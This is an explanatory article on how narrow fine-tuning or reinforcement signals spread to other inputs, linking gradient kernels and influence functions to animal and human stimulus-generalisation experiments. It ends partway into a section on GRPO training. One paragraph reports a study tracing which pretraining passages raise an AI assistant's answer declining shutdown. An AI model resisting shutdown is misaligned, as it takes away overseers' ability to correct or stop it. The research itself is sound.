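# How narrow training signals generalise across input types in learned models

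## What one training example changes in a model

Generalisation, in machine learning, is the effect of training on inputs that the training data did not contain. Most research on it concerns models that learn from large and varied data. Narrow training instead uses one example, or many examples of a single kind. The trainer intends a particular change, such as making the model refuse one request or gain one skill, but the model's behaviour also changes on inputs outside the training data. These extra changes can be helpful or harmful. Narrow training is usually done by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. How far the change spreads depends first on what happens inside the model during a single training step.

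### Parameters, loss and the training step

A neural network computes its output using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Here θ denotes the whole list and f(x) denotes the output on an input x. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a set of scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The algebra is easier to follow with a single output number, such as the score of one answer, and the general case adds mostly bookkeeping.

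The loss, L, is a number that measures how far the output lies from what the trainer wants. For each parameter one can compute a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little and the rest stayed put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient of the loss, ∇L. A training step moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

Δθ = −η ∇L

The learning rate, η (eta), is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Real training takes many such steps, usually using a batch of examples for each step.

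A network uses the same weights for every input, so a training step on one example x generally changes the outputs for other inputs too. Both useful generalisation and unwanted side effects result from these shared weights. A lookup table with one entry per input could change a single answer without affecting the others, but it would have no answer for a new input.

### Kinds of signal and kinds of input

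A training signal is whatever makes an answer more likely (a positive signal) or less likely (a negative one). The simplest is a target answer, which the model should learn to reproduce. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use the standard loss for this case:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the sum, over the tokens of the target answer y, of the negative log probability that the model gives each token after the prompt x and the tokens before it. It is close to zero when the model already expects the target and grows as the target becomes less probable.

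A preference is a pair of answers to the same prompt, of which the trainer favours one; the step raises the favoured answer relative to the other. With a reward, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty pushes the other way. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), fine-tuning methods differ mainly in where their examples come from, how strongly each example counts, and whether that weight may be negative. Seen from a single step, then, all four signals reduce to a push of some strength, up or down, on some answer. (Downward pushes have an awkward arithmetic of their own, since the probability taken from one answer has to go to others.)

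An input type is a class of inputs that differs from others in topic, format, accompanying instruction, language or modality (text, image or sound). The word "dog" and a photo of a dog share a topic but differ in modality.

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. In the usual design, the encoder is a neural network that divides a picture into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A second small network, the projector, converts these into vectors of the same length as the ones that represent words. The language model then processes picture and word vectors in one sequence, using the same weights for both. It encodes each input as a list of internal numbers (activations), called the input's representation. The design does not guarantee that a dog photo and the word "dog" get similar representations, because that depends on how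 the model learned.

### The first-order rule

How much does a step on x alter the output for another input x′? Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*, derive the answer in a few lines. The loss depends on the parameters only through the output f(x), so the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors, and the step becomes

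Δθ = −η (∂L/∂f(x)) ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for x. Now take the other input. When the parameters move a little, f(x′) changes by roughly the sum, over all parameters, of slope times movement, which is the dot product ∇f(x′)·Δθ. Substituting the step gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η K(x′,x) ∂L/∂f(x), with K(x′,x) = ∇f(x′)·∇f(x)

K is the gradient kernel, which measures how much one training step on x changes the output for x′. Many researchers call it the neural tangent kernel.

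The factor ∂L/∂f(x) gives the sign and strength of the training signal and does not involve x′, so the effect on x′ relative to the effect on x depends only on K. For the trained input, K(x,x) is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so a small enough step moves the output for x in the intended direction. For another input x′, K can be large, zero or negative. If it is negative, the output for x′ moves in the opposite direction.

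A parameter adds to K(x′,x) only if it affects both outputs. In a vision-language model, the image encoder's weights don't affect the output for a text-only prompt, so they add nothing to the kernel between a text and a photo. Any effect of text-only training on how the model handles images must therefore come through the language model's weights. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) emphasises that the kernel is also symmetric in x and x′. Training on x can still change the output for x′ by a different amount than training on x′ changes the output for x, because the change also depends on the slope of the loss at the training example. If the model already handles an example perfectly, that slope is near zero, and training on the example barely changes any output.

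For a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens, K becomes a V × V table of numbers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a version of the rule by Ren and Sutherland:

Δ log π(y | x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′,x) G(x,y) + an error of order η²

G holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the scores, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities π, accounting for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives a similar decomposition for classifiers and notes that predictions tend to change less as the probabilities become more peaked. A small observed change on x′ may therefore be due to a small kernel or to a very confident model.

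### Stiffness, local elasticity and influence functions

Several groups derived roughly this quantity in different ways and gave it different names. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) took the loss gradients g₁ and g₂ at two labelled examples. A small gradient step of size ε on the first example changes the loss on the second by about −ε g₁·g₂. If the dot product is positive, the step lowers both losses, and the pair has positive stiffness; if it is negative, lowering one loss raises the other. (With a single output, g₁·g₂ is the gradient kernel times the two loss slopes.) They reported either the sign of the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which removes the effect of their lengths.

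They trained a network on a whole dataset, froze it, and compared gradients across a subset of images, typically about 500, or 3,000 for the dataset with 100 classes. They did not train repeatedly on one example. In the 100-class network, stiffness was highest between images of the same class. It was lower, though still above the average, between classes of the same broader group, and a division between living and non-living things was faintly visible. The network was not given any of these broader groupings as labels. Later, as it overfitted (fitted the peculiarities of its training examples), stiffness fell towards zero even within a class. BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned on a sentence-pair task, behaved much the same within classes, but its stiffness between classes started out negative.

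He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured the change in outputs directly. After one update on x they computed the ratio

S(x,x′) = |change in f(x′)| / |change in f(x)|

and called a network locally elastic if this ratio is large for similar inputs and declines smoothly as inputs become less alike. (Psychologists had long before found such a falling curve in animals and people, which Roger Shepard condensed into a law.) On two synthetic shapes, the correlation between distance and the ratio was −0.97 and −0.92 for nonlinear networks, against −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same sizes. He and Su trace the difference to the neurons. In a simple two-layer network the ratio depends on how many neurons are active for both inputs, and a linear network has no such switch. The preference for related inputs appears very early in training, long before accuracy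 levels off, according to *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021).

Distance between inputs is only a stand-in for the kernel and can mislead. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned small synthetic models for 50 steps on a few examples, 32 in their main comparison, and measured the spillover, meaning the change on a second population of inputs. The spillover followed the overlap of gradient directions. In one set of runs it even grew as the second population moved further away. They moved the population by enlarging its spread, which helps explain the result, since in a linear model a longer input vector has a longer gradient. Still, the result shows that distance alone does not protect inputs from spillover. Penalising movement of the weights away from their starting values reduced that movement but did not remove the spillover.

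The opposite failure, too little generalisation, also occurs. Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, examined networks that predict fluid flow. All their data obeyed the same physical equations and differed only in the kind of starting condition, so a model that had learned the physics should apply what it learned from one kind to the others. But training examples of one kind had almost no influence on predictions for the others, as if each kind were a separate task.

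Influence functions start from the other end and ask which training examples contributed most to a given output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define the influence of an example z on a quantity f as the rate at which f would change if z got slightly more weight in training:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves in each parameter direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the rest of the training data tightly constrains the parameters. Without H⁻¹, only the gradient dot product remains, so the first-order rule is an influence function that does not account for the other training data.

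Computing H exactly is infeasible for a large model, but Grosse and colleagues approximated it for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They looked for the pretraining passages that most raised the probability of an answer in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top passages shared only short strings of words with the answer, while for the largest model they shared its theme of wanting to go on living or operating. Influence between languages was also stronger in larger models. However, influence fell almost to zero when a passage's key phrases appeared in reverse order, so this otherwise abstract generalisation still depended, surprisingly, on the order of phrases.

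In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how far such scores can be trusted. They retrained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that had a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property for one construction, but at most 35% did for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of its two entities, and 19% mentioned both. The plain gradient dot product, which doesn't correct for curvature, was the weakest of the three methods they compared. They used only one training seed, but the difficulty they found is general. Two inputs can have similar gradients because of a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest.

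### Where the rule fails

The rule holds exactly for a vanishingly small step, or for a model whose output is a linear function of its parameters. Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change between them. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a theorem by Pedro Domingos in which the total change at x′ is the sum, over the whole course of training, of the kernel at each moment times the loss slope at that moment. A kernel measured at the start can therefore become inaccurate as training continues. Momentum also carries earlier gradients into later steps, and Adam, a very common optimiser, rescales each parameter's movement, which reweights the effective kernel.

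In very wide networks with very small learning rates, the kernel hardly changes during training. In fine-tuned language models, it changes somewhat. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that their kernel changes in size while its directions stay remarkably stable. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, stress that fine-tuning does not always stay near the linear approximation. A penalty on distance from the original weights can keep it there, but their bound on the error still grows with training time. The hardest cases are those in which training reorganises the model's representations, and Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such changes.

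Luo and colleagues ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention (declining to answer unanswerable questions) in four models of one to seven billion parameters. They then doubled the weight of the top or bottom 2.5% of the data, or deleted it, and retrained the models. The results were unstable and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Replacing the responses in the same examples with abstentions worked far better, and better than doing so in randomly chosen examples. The influence scores did identify examples that mattered, but the first-order estimate did not reliably predict the size or even the sign of the effect of reweighting them.

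The number of repetitions therefore matters as much as the number of examples. The rule describes one step on one example, and several hundred steps on the same example may produce a model that the initial kernel does not predict.

### The dog and the car

A model small enough to work by hand shows why reach is ambiguous even when the rule is exact. It has four features (dog, text, image and car), each with one weight, and its output is the sum of the weights of the features present. The gradient ∇f(x) is then the list of features in x, and K(x′,x) is the number of features that x and x′ share.

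Suppose training lowers the output for the text "dog" by 1, and this input has two features, dog and text. Gradient descent lowers the weight on each feature by 0.5. Lowering either weight alone by 1 would also fit the example, but as Awasthi and colleagues note for linear models under a squared loss, gradient descent settles on the smallest weight change that fits the data. Splitting the change gives a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for changing a single weight. The update rule gives the same result with a loss slope of 1 and η = 0.5. Each input's output falls by 0.5 for every feature it shares with the training example, so the output for the text "dog" falls by 0.5 × 2 = 1. A dog photo shares only the dog feature and an unrelated text about cars shares only the text feature, so their outputs fall by 0.5. A car photo shares neither feature, so its output doesn't change.

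| Input | Features | Change after one example | Change with the car text held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text "dog" | dog, text | −1 | −1 |
| Dog photo | dog, image | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| Text about cars | text, car | −0.5 | 0 |
| Car photo | image, car | 0 | +0.33 |

When a text about a dog is penalised, that single example fits a penalty on "dog" and a penalty on "text" equally well, and the smallest change to the model divides the penalty equally between the two. More training steps would not resolve the ambiguity, because the kernel is constant in a linear model, so the dog photo's score would keep falling half as fast as the text's.

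A second example helps. Suppose the trainer also requires the output for the car text to stay the same. The weight change must now be a times the first training input plus b times the second. The first output must fall by 1 and the second must not change, so 2a + b = −1 and a + 2b = 0, which give a = −2/3 and b = 1/3. The dog weight falls by 0.67 and the text weight by 0.33, while the car weight rises by 0.33 to keep the car text's output constant. The output for the dog photo now falls by 0.67, and the output for the car photo rises by 0.33, although the model was not trained on the car photo. The inverse Hessian in an influence function similarly steers the change away from the direction that the car text constrains. If the trainer had held the dog photo's output at 0 instead, the car text's output would have fallen by 0.67, so the choice of second example determines whether the decrease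 extends to the dog photo or to the car text.

The model also cannot lower its output for the text "dog" and leave the other three inputs unchanged, whatever its weights. The text "dog" and the car photo together contain the same four features as the dog photo and the car text together, so the changes in the two pairs must always have equal sums. A nonlinear network can get around this limit with units that respond to a combination of features. If we add a fifth feature that is present only when "dog" and "text" occur together, the first training example has three features instead of two, and the dog photo and the car text each fall by 0.33 instead of 0.5. Local elasticity is a large-scale way around the same limit.

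More data of the same kind can make a response generalise less well across input types, because narrow training on many examples of one kind tends to attach the response to whatever they have in common. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) describes two examples whose gradients each have a private part and a common part. When the gradients are added, the common part counts twice, so the corresponding parameters move further. Suppose training lowers a model's output by 1 on each of nine texts about nine different objects, including a dog. The text weight, which all nine share, falls by 0.9, and each object's weight falls by 0.1. The output for a text about a tenth object, absent from the training data, then falls by 0.9, while the output for a photo of the dog falls by only 0.1.

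Whether that is a fault depends on what the trainer wanted. *Overgeneralisation* is a learned response that appears on inputs where the trainer did not want it. If the penalty was meant for dogs in any medium, the fall of 0.5 in the car text is overgeneralisation, and the dog photo has, if anything, fallen too little. If the penalty was meant for text, the dog photo's fall is overgeneralisation, and the car text has, if anything, fallen too little. A *spurious correlation* is a link in the training data between an irrelevant feature and the trained answer. For a trainer who cares about the nine objects and not the medium, the link between "text" and the penalty is spurious. Holding the car text at 0 weakens that link by adding a text example without a penalty. With only one training example, every feature of that example, relevant or not, coincides perfectly with the signal.

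## How animals and people generalise from one stimulus

Psychologists studied the ambiguity of a single training example in animals long before it arose in neural networks. They usually train an animal to respond to one stimulus, stop the rewards, and count its responses to other stimuli. The result is a generalisation gradient, a curve showing how the response weakens as stimuli become less like the trained one. (It is unrelated to the gradient of a loss.) Training uses only one stimulus but repeats it heavily, so a pigeon may peck at the same coloured light thousands of times before its first test.

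### Colours, tones and the shifted peak

In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck a disc lit by a single wavelength of light. Each group was trained on one colour, either 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres (nm), a range that runs from green to orange. Pecks earned food only at unpredictable intervals. Crowley (1977) explains in *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension* that animals trained on such a schedule keep responding long after the food stops. Guttman and Kalish could therefore show each bird a long random series of colours and plot its pecking rate against wavelength. The birds pecked fastest at the trained colour and more slowly the further a test colour was from it.

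How sharply responses fall off around a trained stimulus can depend on the training. Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison (1960) gave two groups of pigeons food for pecking while a 1,000-hertz tone sounded. One group heard the tone throughout training. The other also had periods of silence, when pecking earned no food. Jenkins and Harrison then tested the birds with tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz. The first group pecked at about the same rate at every pitch and in silence, while the second group's pecking rate peaked clearly at 1,000 hertz.

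Silence has no pitch, so the second group was not directly taught about pitch. The contrast between tone and silence probably worked the way the car text did in the four-feature model. The disc and the box were present with and without food, so they predicted it poorly, and the response attached to the tone instead. In the first group, the response could attach to the disc and the box, which were present in every test. *Generalization and Decision Theory* (Collins, 1974) reports that the psychologists Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade predicted in 1946 that no gradient would appear without some discrimination training, explicit or implicit. Guttman and Kalish's results with pigeons do not clearly refute this prediction, since a bird that learns to peck at a lit disc has already had to tell it from its darker surroundings.

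Harley Hanson (1959) placed the unrewarded stimulus on the same dimension as the rewarded one. All his pigeons received food for pecking at 550 nm. Four groups also saw a second colour that never brought food, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, and a control group saw only 550 nm. The unrewarded colour made the gradients steeper and moved their peak away from it. Birds trained with 560 nm as the unrewarded colour pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour they had never seen in training. Researchers have since found this effect, called peak shift, in species including bees, goldfish, horses and people. At the University at Buffalo, students learned to pick out a sound made of 7.9 rising sweeps per second. All heard it 20 times, but for some these were mixed with 20 presentations of a slower sound. On a scale of eight test sounds where the trained one ranked fifth, the sounds they later accepted had an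 average rank of 5.4 among students who had heard only the trained sound and 6.1 among those who had heard both.

Kenneth Spence had proposed in 1937 that reward builds a gradient of excitation around one stimulus, non-reward builds a gradient of inhibition around the other, and the animal responds to the difference. Whether the peak moves depends on the shape of the two curves. Suppose the rewarded stimulus is at 0, the unrewarded one is at 1, and inhibition is half as strong as excitation. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves of standard deviation 1, the difference peaks at about −0.29, on the side away from the unrewarded stimulus. With exponential curves, e^(−|x|) − 0.5e^(−|x−1|), the peak stays at 0 because the excitation curve comes to a sharp point there. Subtraction alone also doesn't explain why Hanson's birds pecked faster at their shifted peaks than the control birds did at 550 nm.

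### Illness and shock

After a penalty, an animal may learn to avoid some features of a stimulus more than others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) let thirsty rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash of light and a click at every lick. They then made some of the rats ill with radiation or an injection of lithium chloride, and gave others electric shocks. When they tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided sweet water but readily drank "bright, noisy" water, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

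The taste, the light and the noise had all coincided with the punishment. In the four-feature model, gradient descent divides a penalty equally among such features, but the rats attached nearly all of it to either the taste or the light and noise, depending on the kind of punishment. In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) repeated the experiment with dry food. They gave each of four groups of rats one combination of a cue (the size or flavour of a pellet) and a punishment (X-ray sickness or shock). The rats ate less when flavour was paired with illness or size with shock, but not with the other two pairings.

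The crossover rules out the simplest explanation, that rats notice tastes more than sights and sounds. If that were so, they would have avoided the taste more under both punishments. Similarity between stimuli also cannot predict by itself how far a negative signal generalises, since the same cues generalised differently under different punishments. The first-order rule allows for this because a model with many outputs has a table of kernel values for each pair of inputs, but any curve that assigns one number to each distance cannot represent the difference.

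### Shepard's law

Roger Shepard nevertheless proposed such a curve in 1987. According to a one-line description of Guttman (1958) in *Experiments in Discrimination*, the pecking rate falls in proportion to the difference in wavelength, which would give a straight line. Shepard thought wavelength was the wrong measure, since an equal step in wavelength can look large in one part of the spectrum and small in another. He used multidimensional scaling, which places stimuli in a "psychological space" so that those which subjects confuse, or treat alike, lie close together. He argued that generalisation falls exponentially with distance in that space, for any stimuli and any intelligent organism.

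His explanation treats generalisation as a guess about kinds of things. A bird that has eaten one good worm does not know how varied good worms are. Suppose they occupy some region of the space, which Shepard called a consequential region. On a line, the region is an interval of unknown length s that covers the trained stimulus, and the stimulus may lie anywhere within it. The chance that the interval also covers a second stimulus at distance d is zero if s is smaller than d, and otherwise 1 − d/s. An interval of length 4, for instance, reaches a point 1 unit to the right in three-quarters of its possible positions. Let p(s) be the learner's belief about the length once the first stimulus has turned out to be good. Averaging over all lengths gives the probability of generalising:

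g(d) = ∫ p(s) (1 − d/s) ds, for s from d to infinity

The answer depends on p(s). Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, start from the distribution of sizes that assumes least, in the sense of having maximum entropy for a given average. That distribution is exponential, μ exp(−μs). Long intervals are also likelier to cover a given point, in proportion to their length. Multiplying by s, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives p(s) = μ²s exp(−μs). The s cancels in the integral:

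g(d) = μ² ∫ (s − d) exp(−μs) ds, for s from d to infinity

= μ² exp(−μd) ∫ u exp(−μu) du, with u = s − d running from 0 to infinity

= exp(−μd)

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals 1/μ². With μ = 1, the learner generalises with probability 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.05 at 3.

Shepard and Kannappan write that the result depends remarkably little on the learner's starting beliefs, which is true if those beliefs are reasonably spread out. If the learner instead knew that every region had length 2 (the average under the p(s) above when μ = 1), the probability of generalising would fall in a straight line, reaching 0.5 at a distance of 1 and zero from 2 onwards. The exponential has a long tail because the region might be very large.

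Shepard and Kannappan also built the theory into a small neural network. It had 20 input units in a row, standing for stimuli such as musical pitches, and layers of hidden units that covered wider and wider stretches of the row. Training on one stimulus strengthened the connections from the hidden units it activated, and a second stimulus produced the response to the extent that it activated the same units. (This overlap is the gradient kernel for those connections.) After training on stimulus 10 alone, the response fell exponentially on either side, because they had made the connection strengths fall exponentially from layer to layer. More training scaled the curve up without changing its shape. In a later simulation, whose outcome was less predetermined, they let the lower connections change too and taught the network ten responses in turn to the same five neighbouring stimuli, with 400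 passes through the stimuli for each response. A new response, trained on a single stimulus, then fell more sharply at the edges of that old group, so the earlier training had changed how the new response generalised.

An exponential curve is therefore consistent with Shepard's reasoning but is not strong evidence for it. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that the curve can be derived without a theory of regions. If adding a constant a to every distance d only multiplies the curve by a fixed factor, the curve must be exponential. An exponential has this property because exp(−μ(d + a)) equals exp(−μd) times the fixed number exp(−μa). Frank thinks any reasonable scale of perception must have this invariance.

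### Why several examples narrow the response

Shepard's formula deals with one example, and *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) extended it to several. In one of its illustrations, a doctor knows that a patient with a hormone level of 60, on a scale from 0 to 100, is healthy, and must judge which other levels are healthy. With only one patient, the healthy range is very uncertain. If several more healthy patients have levels near 60, a narrow range seems more likely, because a wide one would probably have produced more scattered values.

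They call this the size principle. If examples come at random from a region of size s, the probability density of any particular example is 1/s. Each new example therefore multiplies the learner's belief in a region that contains it by 1/s, and this favours small regions. After n examples that span a distance r, the probability of generalising to a point at distance d beyond the outermost one is

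g(d) = ∫ (s − r − d) s^(1−n) exp(−μs) ds ÷ ∫ (s − r) s^(1−n) exp(−μs) ds

where the first integral starts at s = r + d and the second at s = r. With one example, n = 1 and r = 0, and this is Shepard's exponential again. For μ = 1 and further examples spread over a distance of 0.5, it gives these values:

| Distance beyond the outermost example | One example | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
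| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Generalisation narrows with more examples only because of the assumption about sampling. Without the factor of 1/s, further examples only rule out the regions that do not contain them, and the curve beyond the outermost example is exp(−μd) however many examples there are. A learner should reason this way when someone has chosen the examples because they are alike, since the learner then cannot infer the size of the region from how close together the examples are. Repeating the same example should not narrow generalisation either, unless the learner mistakes each repetition for a fresh draw.

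The principle applies to classes as well as intervals. Suppose half of all inputs are texts and a learner is deciding whether a penalty covers texts only or everything. One penalised text favours "texts only" by a factor of 2, and nine independent ones favour it by 2⁹, or 512. The linear model in the previous section reached a similar result because the penalty accumulated on the shared text weight, although gradient descent did not take into account how the examples were drawn.

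People follow the size principle fairly often, though not always. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* tests it more directly on a diverse set of data and finds broad support. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that standard models of categorisation predict the opposite effect: the more examples of a category people see, the readier they are to put a new item in it. They kept the surface of the task constant and found that people behaved differently when sorting items into categories than when extending a property, and that beliefs about sampling altered the effect. Gentner objects to a different part of the theory. People usually find it more natural to compare a less prominent thing to a more prominent one than the reverse, and she argues that Tenenbaum and Griffiths's formula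 predicts the opposite.

### How well the law holds

Most of Shepard's evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli such as colours, shapes and speech sounds. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, 2023) used photographs, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They asked 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal was to have an invented enzyme if another animal had it. This produced 390,819 judgments, which they analysed alongside 214,200 existing similarity ratings.

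An exponential fitted both sets better than a straight line, and a flexible curve with many more parameters hardly improved on it. For the generalisation judgments, though, the exponential explained only slightly more of the variation than the straight line (52% against 50% for animals, 32% against 30% for fruits, and 20% against 18% for vegetables). Much of the remaining variation was noise, since two halves of the same data agreed only moderately. A quadratic curve did about as well as the exponential. The data therefore support a fall that is steep at first and then levels off more strongly than they support any exact formula for it. The method is also partly circular, because multidimensional scaling assumes that similarity falls with distance, and Marjieh and colleagues computed the distances from the same judgments that they then plotted against them.

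Other curves sometimes fit better than the exponential. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), people agreed with a partner on how to describe abstract shapes, then described shapes they had not discussed. The more a new shape looked like an old one, the more of the old wording they reused. A quadratic fitted this relation best, with the exponential somewhat behind and the straight line last. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed animal studies in *A century of generalization* and concluded that Gaussian curves describe most gradients better than exponentials. This may be partly because Shepard's law concerns stimuli that the animal can tell apart but might treat alike, and confusion between close neighbours would round off the sharp point of an exponential. When Ken Cheng (2000) tested honeybees on containers in clearly different places, their gradients fitted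 exponentials.

Animals often respond more strongly to a brighter or louder stimulus than to the one they learned. A rule based on distance can't explain this without further assumptions, because no stimulus is closer to the trained one than the trained one itself. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist replace distance with overlap. They describe each stimulus by the activity aᵢ it causes in each receptor cell and calculate the overlap of two stimuli as a·b = Σ aᵢbᵢ, which is also the gradient kernel of a linear model. If the trained stimulus activates two cells at 0.4 each, its overlap with itself is 0.32. A brighter one that activates both at 0.6 has an overlap of 0.48 with the trained stimulus and should produce a stronger response. They also account for an experiment in which some rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and others learned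 the reverse. In both groups, responding increased from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept increasing beyond it.

For neural networks, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, turn the question round and ask what broad generalisation costs. Their simplest model treats two inputs as similar if they lie within some threshold of each other and as unrelated otherwise. It does two tasks. In one it decides which of two stimuli is closer to a new one, which requires generalisation, and in the other it recognises which of the two it is seeing again. If b is the share of all inputs within the threshold of a typical input, then in a uniform space

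chance of generalising correctly = ½ + b − b²

chance of recognising correctly = 1 − b/2

With b near 0, the model recognises perfectly but generalises at chance. With b = ½ it does both correctly 75% of the time, and beyond that both get worse. A small network trained from scratch followed the theory closely, but the version of the theory it matched assumes that similarity falls linearly. The same limits appeared in a convolutional image network and in vision-language models. The evidence for the trade-off therefore seems stronger than the evidence for any particular similarity curve. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) conclude from a broader comparison that AI systems share people's mechanisms of generalisation but differ in how they abstract patterns and apply them to unfamiliar objects.

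### Smooth curves from all-or-none responses

A smooth gradient may also be the average of two distinct responses. Collins describes an experiment by Bernard Migler (1964) in which rats heard fast or slow clicks. After fast clicks a rat could press a lever for food immediately, and after slow clicks it had to wait six seconds. When the click rate was intermediate, the rats almost always pressed either quickly or after about six seconds, and the rate changed only how often they did each. Their average waits were therefore intermediate, which looked like an ordinary gradient.

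Crowley reports a spatial version by Wildemann and Holland (1972). Pigeons learned to peck one place on a panel for one tone and another place for a second tone. When they heard a tone halfway between, they pecked the two trained places about equally often and mostly ignored the space in the middle. This suggests that distance from the training stimulus changes how often the learned response appears without changing the response itself. In an average over many answers, from an animal or a language model, a weakened response can look the same as a full-strength one that appears less often.

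Averaging over individuals can mislead in the same way. *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) reports two experiments in which people learned about colours and then stated the rule they had used. Their generalisation gradients closely matched their stated rules. A shifted peak in the group average could therefore come from combining subgroups that used different rules, even if no subgroup summed excitation and inhibition as Spence supposed.

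### Fear that spreads too far

One of those two experiments used fear conditioning, where a wide gradient is of medical interest. Shmuel Lissek and colleagues (2010) showed people rings of ten sizes. The ring at one end of the range sometimes came with an electric shock, the ring at the other end never did, and the eight sizes in between were only tests. They measured fear by how strongly people blinked at a sudden burst of noise, a startle reflex that is stronger when a person is afraid. They grouped the eight test rings into four steps of increasing difference from the ring paired with shock. The startle reflex stayed raised for only one step in 19 healthy people, but for three steps in 19 patients with panic disorder.

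In Shepard's terms, the patients behaved as if dangerous regions were large (a small μ). Halving μ from 1 to 0.5 raises generalisation at a distance of 2 from 0.14 to 0.37. A wide gradient can be rational, because treating a safe thing as dangerous usually does less harm than treating a dangerous thing as safe. It becomes overgeneralisation when people fear things they have good reason to know are safe. The comparison does not show whether a wide gradient helps cause panic disorder or results from it.

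### From one sense to another

All these gradients run along a dimension within one sense, such as hue, pitch or size. A light and a bell share no obvious dimension, but a response can transfer from one to the other if the animal has experienced them together, an effect psychologists call sensory preconditioning. Wilfred Brogden (1939) presented a bell and a light together to dogs 200 times, with no reward or punishment. He then paired only one of the two with a shock to the paw, until that stimulus alone made the dogs lift the leg. When he presented the other stimulus, these dogs often lifted the leg too, while dogs that had not had the 200 pairings almost never did.

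There are two ways to explain it. The light may call up an expectation of the bell, which in turn calls up an expectation of the shock. Or the early pairings may have given the light and bell a partly shared representation, so that training on one changes the response to both. Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla (1972) found that after rats lost their fear of the shocked stimulus through presentations without shock, they no longer feared its partner either. This result fits both explanations. In a chain of expectations, the shocked stimulus would no longer call up an expectation of shock, and with a shared representation, the unlearning would spread to the partner as the learning did.

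Some properties transfer between senses without any such pairing. Warren Meck and Russell Church (1982) taught rats to classify either visual or auditory signals by duration, and the rats applied the distinction to the other sense. Matching shapes across senses seems to need experience. Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested five children in India, aged 8 to 17, soon after surgery cured them of blindness they had had since birth. The children could match objects by sight alone or by touch alone, but did little better than chance at picking out by sight an object they had just felt. Those whom the researchers could retest improved greatly within days.

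## Training on one mathematics problem

Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem is the closest equivalent, for a language model, of a pigeon's long training on one colour. The model may attempt the problem more than a million times before researchers test it on different problems.

### How one problem supplies many signals

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a problem and its final answer but no worked solution. The model writes several attempts, and a program compares the final answer of each with the stored one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard algorithm, then gives each attempt an advantage, A, based on how its reward r compares with the others in its group:

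A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training step makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one of eight attempts is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If seven are right, each right attempt gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

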